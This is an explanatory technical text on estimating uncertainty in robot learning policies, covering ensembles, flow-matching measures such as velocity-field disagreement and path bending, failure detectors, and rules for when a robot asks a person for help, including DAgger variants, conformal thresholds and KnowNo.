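Dropout produces several predictions from one network by switching off randomly chosen units on each pass. The variance of the predicted means across passes then replaces the disagreement between separately trained models.

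However, this variance also depends on how the network spreads a prediction across its units. Suppose the last layer predicts a reach of 0.30 m by adding up contributions from its units, and each unit stays on with a probability of 0.8. Dropout scales up the remaining contributions to keep the average at 0.30 m. Five equal contributions give a standard deviation of 6.7 cm, while a hundred give 1.5 cm. Neither number depends directly on how many demonstrations support the prediction. In Choi and colleagues' missing-data test, the variance across 50 dropout passes with the same probability hardly rose in the empty quarter.

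Ensembles can also miss epistemic uncertainty, because their members can make the same mistake. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* shows this on artificial data with almost no noise. The ensemble's members shared a systematic error in their mean predictions, so they disagreed little. The error instead inflated the variances they predicted, which made a lack of knowledge appear as aleatoric uncertainty. The paper argues that dropout has a similar problem, because it too restricts which functions a network can easily learn.

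*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which appears as disagreement between members, and an invisible part, which consists of errors they all share. In language models, the visible share grows with scale. This is encouraging for large policies, but *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) gives a reason for caution, because if each member behaves like an average of many smaller models, the members agree more closely than the smaller models do.

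For example, in Case B from the first section, the models' means had a variance of 0.0096 square metres, out of a total of 0.01. If each ensemble member were the combined prediction of 100 such models, drawn independently, the variance between members would fall to about 0.0001. The remaining 0.0099 would be variance within each member and count as aleatoric, although nobody had collected another demonstration.

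Training an ensemble's members separately helps, but may still leave the ensemble overconfident. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble whose members share part of their network and predict a robot's motion. Replacing them with independently trained networks improved calibration by a factor of 2.03, but at a horizon of 100 steps the new ensemble was still overconfident by a factor of 5.2. Intervals that should have contained the true outcome about 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time.

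Few groups can afford to pretrain several large robot policies, so an ensemble of fully independent ones is impractical for most. Engineers can instead fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same robot data, in a different order for each copy. The copies share the same pretraining, so a gap or mistake in it can affect all of them.

### What the spread of sampled actions measures

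Many recent VLA models generate actions by flow matching. During training, the engineer's program takes a demonstrated action x₁ and random noise x₀ and mixes them as

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action). The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the mixture, the time t and the robot's observation. Many pairs of noise and action pass through the same mixture, so the best prediction is their average velocity. To act, the robot starts from new noise and follows the predicted velocities, often in ten steps. The result is usually a chunk of several dozen future actions, of which the robot carries out the first part before it plans again.

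Different starting noise can lead to different actions, which lets one policy represent both routes around a box. The robot can also compute a simple uncertainty score by generating 20 or 30 action chunks from the same observation and measuring how widely they spread.

This spread comes from a single set of weights, so it corresponds to H(a | s, w) in the aleatoric part of the entropy formula from the first section. If a policy has perfectly learned both routes, 0.10 m to either side of the box, its samples have a standard deviation of at least 0.10 m. The policy therefore appears uncertain, even though either sample would take the robot safely past the box.

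The opposite error is also possible, because in an unfamiliar kitchen a network may turn all noise into nearly the same wrong action. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) argues more generally that entropy or confidence from one model cannot capture doubt about whether that model is the right one. Unfamiliar inputs often make a policy's samples spread out, but they are not guaranteed to.

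*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that ambiguity raised the entropy of sampled action chunks in a simulated task where a robot puts two moka pots on a stove. Samples can differ in which pot the robot picks up first and how it approaches that pot. Entropy was much higher than on the other tasks in the same group, even though each choice could be precise in itself.

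Ben-Ami and colleagues separate the two sources of spread with the law of total covariance. At an intermediate stage of the path from noise to action, the total spread of actions is the average spread still possible from each point the path might have reached, plus the spread between those points' average actions. Near the end of the path, the first part describes variation around the chosen movement, and the second describes variation between strategies. They compute the first part at t = 0.9 from how neighbouring paths converge, without generating other action chunks.

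The robot replans sooner when uncertainty rises sharply within a chunk. On the moka-pot task, using the local measure led to 14.7% fewer decisions than using the entropy of sampled chunks, with the same 75% success rate. On a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 47.1% when replanning by entropy, 51.8% at a fixed interval, and 52.3% with the local measure, a small advantage over the fixed interval. Because the local measure comes from one model, it can be low even when the robot is following a precise but mistaken plan.

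### Velocity-field disagreement

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the robot has to compare what different models have learned, and comparing their average actions is not enough. For example, one policy might pass a box on either side with equal probability, while another always drives straight into it. Both have an average sideways position of zero, so the variance of their means is zero even though they behave very differently.

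Comparing individual samples causes a different problem, because two identical policies that start from independent noise will choose opposite sides of the box half the time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems with their measure, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares the velocity fields that generate the actions.

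The derivation starts from the mutual information between the action and the model's weights. For an ensemble of M models with action distributions p₁ to p_M, and p̄ as the average of these distributions,

I(a; w | s) ≈ (1/M) ∑ᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄) ≤ (1/M²) ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are the same. The inequality holds because the divergence from a mixture of distributions is never larger than the average divergence from its components. Computing the right-hand side requires only comparisons between pairs of models.

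This upper bound can be loose. If one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to left and the other assigns 0.9 to right, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. As both models become certain, the mutual information approaches one bit, but the bound grows without limit.

Computing D directly from two flow-matching policies would be too expensive. Römer and colleagues instead follow how the divergence builds up between noise and action. At t = 0 both models start from the same noise distribution, so D is zero. As t increases, probability moves along each model's velocity field u, and D changes at the rate

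dD/dt = E[(u₁ − u₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)]

where E averages over the first model's intermediate points, and p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions at time t. For the mixing rule above, the slope of the log-density is

∇log p(x) = (t u(x) − x)/(1 − t)

The −x terms cancel when one slope is subtracted from the other, which leaves t/(1 − t) times the difference in velocity. Adding up the changes from noise to action gives

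D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ t/(1 − t) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² dt

To estimate the VFD, the robot draws some noise and follows one model's path. At each step it computes both models' velocities at the same point, squares their difference and multiplies the result by t/(1 − t). It then repeats this along the other model's path and averages. Because the velocities are compared at the same point, two policies that have learned the same pair of routes around the box have a VFD of zero, whichever route a sample takes. If one drives into the box instead, their velocities differ.

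The formula is exact for ideal velocity fields, but a robot evaluates it at only a few steps. With ten steps, the weight t/(1 − t) rises from 0 at the first step to 9 at the last, and the calculation stops before t = 1, where the weight would be infinite. The effect of this omission is visible in a simple case where two models predict Gaussian actions with means 0.12 m apart and the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 m.

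| Standard deviation of each model | Exact divergence | Ten-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 18 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 m | 0.72 | 0.56 |

A gap of 0.12 m matters more when both models are precise, and both columns have higher values in that case. But the ten-step estimate misses most of the divergence between the precise models, so VFD is better for ranking situations than for measuring information in bits.

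Römer and colleagues checked the ranking on an artificial problem where every input had two overlapping clusters of valid outputs. They trained five models on inputs from a ring-shaped region. VFD was high far from the ring, and its pattern was close to that of the models' actual divergence from the true distribution.

### Predicting success and detecting failure

Römer and colleagues tested whether VFD is higher on robot tasks that a policy performs badly. They evaluated three policies on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-stage household tasks, using an ensemble of two fine-tuned copies of each policy. SmolVLA and X-VLA are VLA models with 550 million and 900 million weights. FastWAM has 6 billion weights and builds on a model that predicts video.

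The researchers computed VFD from images of the starting scene and compared it with the success rate on each task. The table gives the negative of Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over 15 rounds in which they added randomly chosen demonstrations. A value of 1 means success always falls as uncertainty rises, and 0 means there is no such trend.

| Policy | VFD | Gaussian fit to the ensemble's actions | Distance between the ensemble's actions | Entropy of one policy's samples |
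|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.29 |

VFD did best with all three policies, and the Gaussian fit came second. The Gaussian fit starts the members from the same noise, which removes some of the variation between valid routes, whereas the distance measure uses independent noise. For FastWAM, tasks with more varied samples tended to succeed more often, the opposite of how a warning signal should behave. Two scores based on how well SmolVLA's language model predicts its input were close to useless, at 0.10 and −0.04.

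The advantage over the Gaussian fit is less certain with X-VLA, where it is 0.05 and the Gaussian fit's result had a standard deviation of 0.06 across three training runs. Success also depends on more than gaps in the policy's knowledge. Römer and colleagues point out that a scene may look simple but involve difficult contact between objects, which a score based on the starting image can miss.

Adding more members to the SmolVLA ensemble made little difference. The researchers also created the second model with a Laplace approximation, which draws new weights for the last layer from a Gaussian around the trained ones. This took about five hours per checkpoint, compared with half an hour to fine-tune a second copy, and VFD then predicted success much worse. Their method SAVE uses VFD to choose which demonstrations to collect.

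A robot can also compute VFD during a task to warn of failure. Römer and colleagues tested this in three settings. In Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into place under the training conditions. LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO tasks, for example with new camera angles, lighting or object positions. In the third setting, a real arm controlled by SmolVLA placed a bowl, stacked bowls or put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background.

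The researchers set each alarm threshold from 10 or 20 successful runs per task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures that trigger an alarm and the percentage of successes that do not, so guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Push-T | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 64% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
| logpZO (novelty of the observation) | 53% | 68% | 70% | 64% |
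| RND-OE (novelty of the observation) | 50% | 67% | 69% | 62% |
| ACE (entropy of sampled actions) | 55% | 75% | 54% | 61% |
| STAC (consistency between successive chunks) | 55% | 70% | 43% | 56% |

VFD's average is 8 percentage points above that of the best existing method, mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. Averaged over the three settings, VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. A bowl of fruit in the background makes an image unfamiliar without changing how the robot should act, so two policies may still agree on the movement.

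On the real arm, VFD leads logpZO by only 3 points. It detected 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. On the drawer task it detected 30% of failures, and its balanced accuracy was 60%, compared with 71% for logpZO. It also tended to raise alarms later. On a version of the score that rewards early detection, VFD averages 60% and logpZO about 59%. A robot that needs to stop before it drops something may gain less from VFD than the headline figure suggests.

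### How much the path bends

VFD needs a second set of weights. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, look for uncertainty in the path that a single policy already computes when it turns noise into an action. The ideal velocity at a point x is

u(x, t) = (m(x, t) − x)/(1 − t)

where m is the average of all the actions that could still result from that point. If only one action is possible, m never changes and the path is a straight line at constant speed. If several are possible, m moves as the noise clears, and the path bends or changes speed.

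Suppose the two valid actions are −1 and +1, and the noise starts at 0.2. At first both actions are almost equally likely, so the path moves towards their average, 0, at a velocity of −0.2. Later, +1 becomes much more likely, so the path turns round and approaches +1 at a velocity of about 2.5. Rao and colleagues add up the changes in velocity between steps and divide the total by the average speed. In this example, ten steps give a score of about 2.9, compared with zero when there is only one valid action.

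An unfamiliar observation can also bend the path, because the network has to extrapolate and the velocities it predicts at neighbouring points may be inconsistent. Rao and colleagues trained a small flow-matching model on observations with either one or two groups of valid actions, and held back a third set of observations from training. The paths were nearly straight for observations with one group of valid actions, and curved for those with two groups and for the held-back set. They found similar patterns in π0.5, a large VLA model, near moments of contact and after unexpected collisions. For the small model, they picked clear examples, including the held-back observation with the most curved paths, so the comparison shows that these patterns can occur but not how often.

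Ambiguity and unfamiliarity both raise the score, so a high score can indicate a problem but not which kind. A robot that stopped whenever the score was high would also stop where it had two good routes. In one test, π0.5 steered an arm through a field of six obstacles, and the score was high at points where resampled actions took different routes.

Rao and colleagues compared the path-bending score with the spread of resampled actions for four VLA models and their small model, on up to three benchmarks each. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.38 to 0.83 when the score covered the whole path. Leaving out the last steps often raised the correlation, because dividing by 1 − t magnifies small errors near the end. With the best cut-off for each combination, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. These results show that path bending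 is a good substitute for sampling, but not that it measures epistemic uncertainty, since ambiguity can also spread the samples.

Rao and colleagues tested the score as a failure detector by running the four VLA models on LIBERO and on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The detector raised an alarm when the score had stayed above its normal level for long enough, with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms near 10%. Despite its simplicity, path bending detected 66% of failures on average, compared with 60% for STAC and 55% for both ACE and FIPER, which combines ACE with RND-OE. Only SAFE, a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures, did better, at 68%.

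The average combines very different results from different settings. Path bending detected 87% of SmolVLA's failures on LIBERO, but only 40% of those of another model, VLA-JEPA, on RoboCasa. The comparison also limited each trained detector to 32 runs, to reflect how many would realistically be available, and logpZO detected 41% of failures under that limit. When Römer and colleagues trained logpZO on the policy's own demonstrations, it was VFD's closest competitor. Neither group tested the other's new score, so the results do not show whether VFD or path bending detects more failures on the same task.

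Path bending does not detect confident mistakes. In one run, the robot turned on one burner when the instruction was to turn off another. The score stayed low because the policy misinterpreted the instruction before it began to generate a movement, and the movement itself was clear. VFD could detect such a mistake if the second model interpreted the instruction correctly, but two copies of the same pretrained model might make the same error. Path bending also missed failures in tasks that needed great precision, such as pressing a small microwave button. Some of its false alarms came from runs in which the robot fumbled, tried again and succeeded.

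A single model can also give an uncertainty score if it is trained to predict its own error. In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) train a model to predict a variance along with each velocity, and they carry that variance forward to the finished sample. In their image-generation experiments, images with higher variance tended to have lower quality and weaker support from the training data. They did not test the method on robots. Because the variance is also learned, it may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

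### Running costs

These scores take widely different amounts of time to compute, which matters when a robot has to plan several times a second. The figures below come from different models and hardware, so the ratios are more informative than the times in milliseconds.

| Method | What the robot computes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | One pass through one network | 48 ms |
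| Dropout | 50 passes through one network | 1,209 ms, about 25 times the mixture density network |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 20 chunks instead of one | 583 ms instead of 68 ms (8.5 times) |
| Local spread around one chunk | One chunk and 40 probes of nearby paths | 204 ms instead of 68 ms (3 times) |
| VFD, two models | Eight chunks, compared at four steps | 259 ms instead of 170 ms (1.5 times) |
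| VFD, four models | The same with three extra models | 421 ms instead of 170 ms (2.5 times) |
| Path bending | Arithmetic on velocities the policy has already computed | No extra passes |

An ordinary ensemble needs a separate pass and additional memory for each member. With VFD, using four models raised balanced accuracy on the real arm from 73% to 78%. Comparing two models on a single chunk at a single step gave 70% and added only 32 ms.

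Römer and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the first model's weights instead of training a second model. This added 29 ms and gave 68% accuracy. However, accuracy depends on the amount of noise, and it fell below 46%, worse than guessing, with the strongest noise they tried on the vision and language part of the network.

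## When the robot hands control to a person

An uncertainty score does not by itself tell a robot when to call a person. A call has a cost, since someone must leave other work, understand the scene and take over, and it is worth making only if the help prevents enough failures. The robot should ask when

(P − H) × cost of a failure > cost of asking

where P is the probability that the robot fails on its own and H is the probability that the attempt fails even with help. Suppose a failure costs 20 minutes, asking costs 2 minutes, and 5% of helped attempts still fail. Help must then lower the probability of failure by more than 2/20, or 10 percentage points, so the robot should ask when its own risk is above 15%. If a failure damages the arm and costs 200 minutes, the threshold drops to 6%.

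A robot therefore has no reason to ask for help when randomness would make a person fail just as often. Suppose ripe figs burst in the gripper 30% of the time, whether the robot or a person controls it. P and H are both 30%, so asking would not help, even though the robot's risk is twice the 15% threshold. A robot with two good routes around a box also has no reason to ask, because P is low even though its actions vary widely.

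Asking a person can resolve uncertainty that looks aleatoric from the robot's inputs. If a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, more demonstrations will not reveal which one this user means, but the user already knows. Handing control to an operator does not help a robot with high epistemic uncertainty if the operator sees the scene through a blurred camera and would do no better.

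The formula leaves out the benefit of learning from what the person does, so a robot in training may reasonably ask more often than the formula suggests. The same comparison applies if the helper is a stronger policy instead of a person.

### Handover rules for robots in training

Most handover rules rely on signals that tend to accompany failure instead of estimating P and H. Each new rule is meant to fix a weakness in the signals used before it.

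In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe a method they first published in 2009. The robot pauses and requests a demonstration if its situation is unfamiliar or if it cannot choose clearly between actions. A situation is unfamiliar if the nearest demonstrated state is more than three times as far away as demonstrated states usually are from each other. The choice of action is unclear if a classifier's confidence in it is no higher than its average confidence when it misclassifies held-back demonstrations. The robot needs the distance test as well because a classifier can be very confident in a region with no demonstrations if similar demonstrations surround it.

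The test used a simulated car that drove at 60 mph through slower traffic and could only keep its lane or move left or right. With a separate confidence threshold for each decision boundary, the car finished learning after 504 demonstrations, compared with 1,008 with a single hand-picked threshold and 1,300 when the teacher decided what to demonstrate. With the separate thresholds, it still spent 1.9% of its test drive in contact with other cars. When the teacher could also correct mistakes afterwards, the contact fell to zero after 703 demonstrations. With corrections alone, it fell to zero after 547, but the car had 278 collisions while learning, compared with 188 when thresholds and corrections were combined. The only teacher was one of the researchers.

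Chernova and Veloso also found that their robot asks too often when demonstrations conflict. If an obstacle blocks the way and teachers pass it sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the classifier's confidence stays low no matter how many demonstrations they add, and the robot keeps asking. They addressed this by detecting such conflicts and storing them in the policy as a free choice between the actions.

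*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a problem with training a policy only on demonstrations in which the expert is in control. When the policy makes a small mistake, it drifts into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

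DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) lets the learner control the robot part of the time. At each step, the program randomly gives control to the expert or the learner, and the expert's chance of getting it shrinks with each round of training. In each round, the expert states the right action for every state the robot visits, and the program adds these answers to the data and retrains the policy. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. The learner therefore trains on states that its own mistakes lead to, but DAgger hands over control without regard to danger and needs an answer from the expert for every state visited.

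SafeDAgger uses a prediction instead of a coin toss to decide when the expert drives. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) train a small second network on the internal features of a driving network. It predicts whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert takes over, and only these moments are added to the training data. In a racing simulator, a policy trained only on demonstrations completed every lap with this safeguard, and the expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy could drive without help. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the road, so the results do not show how well a person would respond when asked to take over.

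A fixed limit on how far the learner's action may deviate from the expert's is too strict in open space and too loose beside a wall. An untrained policy can also meet the limit by chance. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore let the learner act only if its action is close to the expert's and the policies in an ensemble also agree with one another. They reason that experts avoid danger, so a state unlike the demonstrations is more likely to be dangerous.

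In a pendulum experiment, the learner acted in the same fraction of states under either test alone. Under the agreement test, it acted in states around the demonstrations, while under the deviation test it acted in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where its action happened to match the expert's. On a simulated running robot, the agreement test alone trained a better learner than the deviation test alone for the same loss of performance during training. Using both tests was safer than using either alone, but it improved the learner only slightly, and only at some settings.

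*CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses this rule as its baseline. In that version, the expert supplies an action at every time step, which removes the handover delay but keeps a person at the controls throughout. The rule also assumes that the expert mostly does the task one way. At the box, ensemble members that each predict a single action would all predict the middle, while the expert passes 0.10 m to one side. With a deviation limit below 0.10 m, the learner would never be allowed to pass the box.

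### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

Menda and colleagues had no method for choosing the thresholds, and their rule can miss bottlenecks, which are states that are familiar to the robot but leave little room for error. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems.

ThriftyDAgger calls a person if a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much an ensemble of policies disagrees. A network learns to estimate how likely the robot is to reach its goal from the current state, and the risk is one minus that estimate. The estimate gives less weight to success that takes longer to reach, so the risk can rank states but can't be used directly in the cost rule as a probability of failure. For instance, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps would have a risk of 63%.

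The program sets the thresholds according to how often the user is willing to be called. If that is 1% of time steps, it sets each threshold at the value that 1% of previously visited states exceed. In a simulated task, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk has fallen below its median. This stricter condition for giving control back prevents rapid switching between robot and person.

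The task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the policies started from 30 demonstrations, and a person helped through a keyboard during training. The last two columns are averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | Trigger for a handover | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Handovers per episode | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
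| Imitation only | None | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted deviation | 24 | 17 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted deviation, with a stricter return rule | 48 | 11 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | The person's own judgement | 57 | 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Novelty | 49 | 18 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Risk | 49 | 12 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

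ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from about twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its lead. The extra actions probably do not explain all of it, because the version without novelty used 35.1 human actions per episode and succeeded only 49 times. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

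Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as the number of handovers multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the number of actions per handover. By the averages above, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than SafeDAgger does when each switch takes more than about eight time steps. If switching took no time, ThriftyDAgger's burden would be more than twice SafeDAgger's.

A budget controls roughly how often the robot asks for help, whether or not asking is worthwhile. With a 1% budget, a nearly perfect policy would still call someone in its riskiest 1% of states, and a poor policy may need far more help than the budget allows.

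### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from a target error rate instead of a budget. It works with any uncertainty score, even a badly calibrated one. For example, an engineer could use it to keep false alarms to 10% of successful runs.

1. Record 99 successful runs that played no part in training the policy.
2. Note the highest uncertainty score in each run.
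3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.90, round up if necessary, and use the score in that position, here the 90th smallest, as the threshold.
5. In later runs, raise an alarm when the score goes above it.

The method works because the score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the calibration scores. The run triggers an alarm only if its score is in the top ten, which happens at most 10% of the time. A lower limit on false alarms requires more calibration runs. With ten runs, even a threshold at the highest score only limits false alarms to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

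The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. With any one set, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 5% and 17%. The guarantee also averages over situations, so a robot could still meet it while raising false alarms in half its successful runs on one task, if that task makes up a fifth of its work and the robot raises none elsewhere. Because every calibration run was a success, the guarantee does not cover how many failures the robot will detect.

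The guarantee no longer holds in a novel situation. In a kitchen unlike the ones in the calibration runs, the robot's scores need not follow the old ranking. They may all be high, so that the robot calls for help constantly, or they may stay low even when the policy is wrong, so that it never triggers an alarm. The 99 runs don't indicate which will happen. This is a serious limitation, because a robot is most likely to need help in an unfamiliar kitchen.

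### KnowNo: a question when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a large language model. In its method, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each of the five.

For calibration, the researchers label the right option in each example scenario. Each scenario's score is one minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means the confidence was low. With 99 scenarios and a 10% allowance, they would again take the 90th smallest score. If that score were 0.7, the robot would keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.3.

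Suppose a person asks for "the bowl" and the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4. Both options remain in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.9, only that option would remain, and the robot would go ahead without asking. On average, the set contains the right option at least 90% of the time. If the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, the robot will also choose correctly at least 90% of the time.

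Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and tightened the allowance so the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step. The allowance then covers the whole task, so errors do not add up from step to step.

In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Under the example's assumptions about the time lost to failures and questions, asking this often would still save time, because reducing failures by 36 percentage points saves about 7 minutes per trial, more than three questions would take.

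In an office kitchen, the target was for the robot to choose the right plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87% but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it could still fail to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee applies to the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot describes the objects correctly and the person answers correctly. It does not require a good language model. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list, the robot still chose the right plan in 87% of trials, but it needed help in 86% of them instead of 67%.

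### Recalibrating as answers arrive

Each time a person answers or takes over, the robot learns whether its uncertainty estimate was right. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use this information to adjust the estimate during the task. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the robot's predicted action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Whenever a person supplies the right action, the width q changes by the rule

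q → q + (γ/p) (error − α)

where the error is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the error allowance, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving an answer at that moment.

With α = 0.1, γ = 1 cm and an answer at every step, a miss widens the interval by 9 mm and a hit narrows it by 1 mm. The width settles where hits outnumber misses nine to one. If answers arrive only half the time, each adjustment is twice as large to compensate.

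This helps when the person changes their mind about how to do the task. Zhao and colleagues taught a seven-jointed arm to wipe a drawn line with a straight stroke, and the expert later switched to a zigzag. The scene looked the same, so nothing in it would make the predictions of an ensemble trained on straight strokes diverge. The expert's answers fell outside ConformalDAgger's interval, so the interval widened. The robot asked for more help than it did with EnsembleDAgger and learned the zigzag sooner.

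This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including novel ones, but only in the long run. If errors can be as large as 0.5 m and the other settings are as above, Zhao and colleagues' formula limits the gap between the actual and intended error rates to 51 divided by the number of steps. The robot would therefore need about 1,000 answered steps to guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments end, and they rely on experiments to show that the method is useful sooner.

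Recalibration also depends on human input, so if a robot is confidently wrong and does not ask for help, and nobody steps in, its interval never changes. The interval widens only after a miss, so the method cannot warn of the first mistake in a new situation.

### FIPER: an alarm only when two scores are high

A robot without an expert at hand can look for signs of failure in both its observations and its actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in FIPER, one of the detectors compared in the previous section. FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions also have high entropy. Either sign alone can be harmless, since a policy may cope well with an unfamiliar object, and demonstrators may have acted in varied ways in a familiar scene.

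To measure how unfamiliar an observation is, the researchers take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The second network's error tends to be larger on other observations because it was not trained on them.

The action score divides the space of hand positions into bins and uses entropy to measure how evenly the sampled actions fill them. Suppose half the samples pass a box on the left and half on the right, with each group inside a single bin. The entropy is one bit whether the groups are 0.2 m or 1 m apart, although the variance is 25 times as large in the second case. If the samples spread evenly over eight bins, the entropy is three bits. A clear choice between two routes therefore scores lower than no clear plan, but higher than a single route.

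FIPER adds up each score over the most recent steps. Römer and colleagues found that using only the current step caused many more false alarms. Adding up the scores over the whole run delayed detection, because failed runs then differed from successful ones mainly in being longer.

FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). It needs no examples of failure, only 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method, and its alarms came, on average, at 30% of the maximum run length.

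FIPER's results depend heavily on how an engineer sets the thresholds. The best-scoring setting detected 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A more conservative threshold detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. With a constant threshold and either score alone able to trigger the alarm, FIPER detected 93% of failures and raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs.

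The table compares these differences using the example figures, assuming 100 runs, 10 of which would fail without help. As before, asking takes 2 minutes and 5% of helped attempts fail, including some that would have succeeded if the person had left the robot alone.

| Setting | Alarms per 100 runs | False alarms | Total cost if a failure costs 20 min | Total cost if a failure costs 200 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
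| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 200 min | 2,000 min |
| Both scores, conservative threshold | 22 | 14 | 121 min | 819 min |
| Both scores, best-scoring threshold | 41 | 32 | 140 min | 667 min |
| Either score, constant threshold | 61 | 51 | 196 min | 867 min |

The conservative threshold gives the lowest total loss when failures do little harm, but the more sensitive one is better when they do serious harm. An alarm that goes off for either score reduces the loss by almost nothing when failures do little harm. Because failures are rare, most alarms are false in every row, even with a fairly accurate detector.

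The formal limit on false alarms does not apply to FIPER's best-scoring threshold, which varies over time. In theory it does apply to the conservative threshold, but the researchers averaged their results over allowed rates of 1% to 10%, so a false-alarm rate of 16% is well above the intended level. One likely reason is that the tests included blocks of different sizes and objects in new positions, while the calibration runs did not. This weakness of conformal thresholds in novel situations appears here with changes far smaller than a move to a new home.

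### Learning when help will be useful

All these methods focus on how likely the robot is to fail, but the cost rule also depends on how well a person would do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a policy that accounts for both. Their robot explores tunnels and rough ground, and a remote operator can help by placing waypoints on a map.

The policy reads the last 100 time steps of the robot's motion and progress, along with a map of nearby obstacles. One part of the network predicts how much ground the robot will cover on its own, and another predicts how much it will cover after help. A third part decides whether to call the operator. It learns from recorded missions by reinforcement learning, favouring decisions that led to high rewards. The reward is highest when the robot calls and the operator's help leads to progress, and the robot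 loses a point if the help achieves nothing. The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with simulated operators modelled on 27 people.

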